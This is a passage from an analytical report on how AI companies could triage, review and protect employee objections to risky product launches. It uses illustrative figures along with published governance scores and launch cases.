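Companies can reduce the delay through triage, a quick first look to decide which objections deserve a full investigation. Suppose the reviewer dismisses 80% of the false alarms but also, by mistake, one of the four sound objections. About eight objections go forward, and three of them are sound. The company avoids most of the delay but releases a harmful product that one of its employees had warned about.

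The person who triages objections should therefore work outside the product team and give more weight to how bad the harm would be than to how well the employee has proved it. For example, a hunch about a risk to suicidal users should be heard before a fully documented complaint about a clumsy menu. If a second employee independently raises an objection that was dismissed, someone other than the person who dismissed it should review it.

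Twenty-nine objections a year is a small number compared with the reports that large companies already sort. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) says the company processed more than 11,000 submissions to its security response centre in 2025 and has a scale for grading the severity of common AI security and content problems. The objections may be harder to grade than security reports, though, because an expert can often reproduce a security flaw in an afternoon, while a teenager's dependence on a chatbot may take months to show.

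Reviewers also get tired, which is a subtler problem. A reviewer who has just investigated six false alarms will find it hard to take the seventh objection seriously. If reviewers came to ignore half of the sound objections, dissent would catch 20% of harmful launches instead of 40%. At a company whose reviewers rely on the form, the share of harmful launches that slip through would rise from 27% to 36%. Rotating the work among several people should help, as should telling them about past objections that proved right. Employees also tire of objecting, especially if they never hear what happened to their last objection.

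The combined process also makes it harder to keep objections confidential, because more people handle each one. If reviewers interview the engineers only after a complaint, the product manager will know that an engineer complained. Interviewing them before every major launch avoids this, so it protects engineers better than a promise of secrecy, though it takes more of the reviewers' time.

The company also has to protect its users' privacy. A reviewer who reads chatbot logs to find out how many users are children will also read what those children confided. Reviewers should see counts wherever possible, and conversations only when counts aren't enough.

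### Evidence on partial and full combinations

No AI company seems to have adopted the full combination, and none has published results showing whether it works. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic highest, at 34% overall, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

The gap was widest in governance, which includes board oversight, internal challenge and protection for staff who speak up. The median score there was 20%, but a company that copied its best peers would score 75%. Governance should be one of the easier areas to improve, since banks, airlines and nuclear operators have used similar arrangements for decades. However, the scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has published.

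Evidence on partial combinations comes mostly from single cases. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite doubts from testers, who had no measurements to cite, but held back GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers with test results objected. This suggests that objections work better when backed by hard evidence, but OpenAI was also under greater public pressure in 2026, so it is difficult to tell how much the evidence contributed.

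Broader studies, such as Hadley and colleagues' interviews about review boards and Stubben and Welch's analysis of hotlines, have examined one safeguard at a time. Neither study tested whether a review board works better when the company also has a hotline.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for dissent comes closer to combining all of these safeguards. The commission's experience shows that an organisation can run such a system and still get its work done. It is much harder to show that the system has made power plants safer. The commission is also a regulator, so unlike an AI company, it has no product of its own to launch.

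Experiments would help, but researchers have done few. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. Researchers therefore have a good idea of what practitioners think goes wrong but know much less about which remedies work.

The companies have some of the missing figures. OpenAI lists employee escalations, automated monitoring and users' support tickets among the ways it detects safety incidents, but it hasn't published how many incidents staff detected first. Anthropic regularly updates its board on staff reports, but it hasn't made a general commitment to publish them. No company has revealed how many launches changed because an employee objected, or how often an objection it rejected later proved right. The last figure would be especially useful because it would show how many supposed false alarms were justified.

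A large company such as Microsoft could test how well its review forms capture risks. It could pick 250 of its nearly 2,500 yearly reviews of generative AI at random, have reviewers interview the engineers without their managers, and count the reviews where the engineers described a group of users or a serious harm that the form had left out. If there were 25 such reviews, Microsoft could expect similar gaps in about 225 of the rest.
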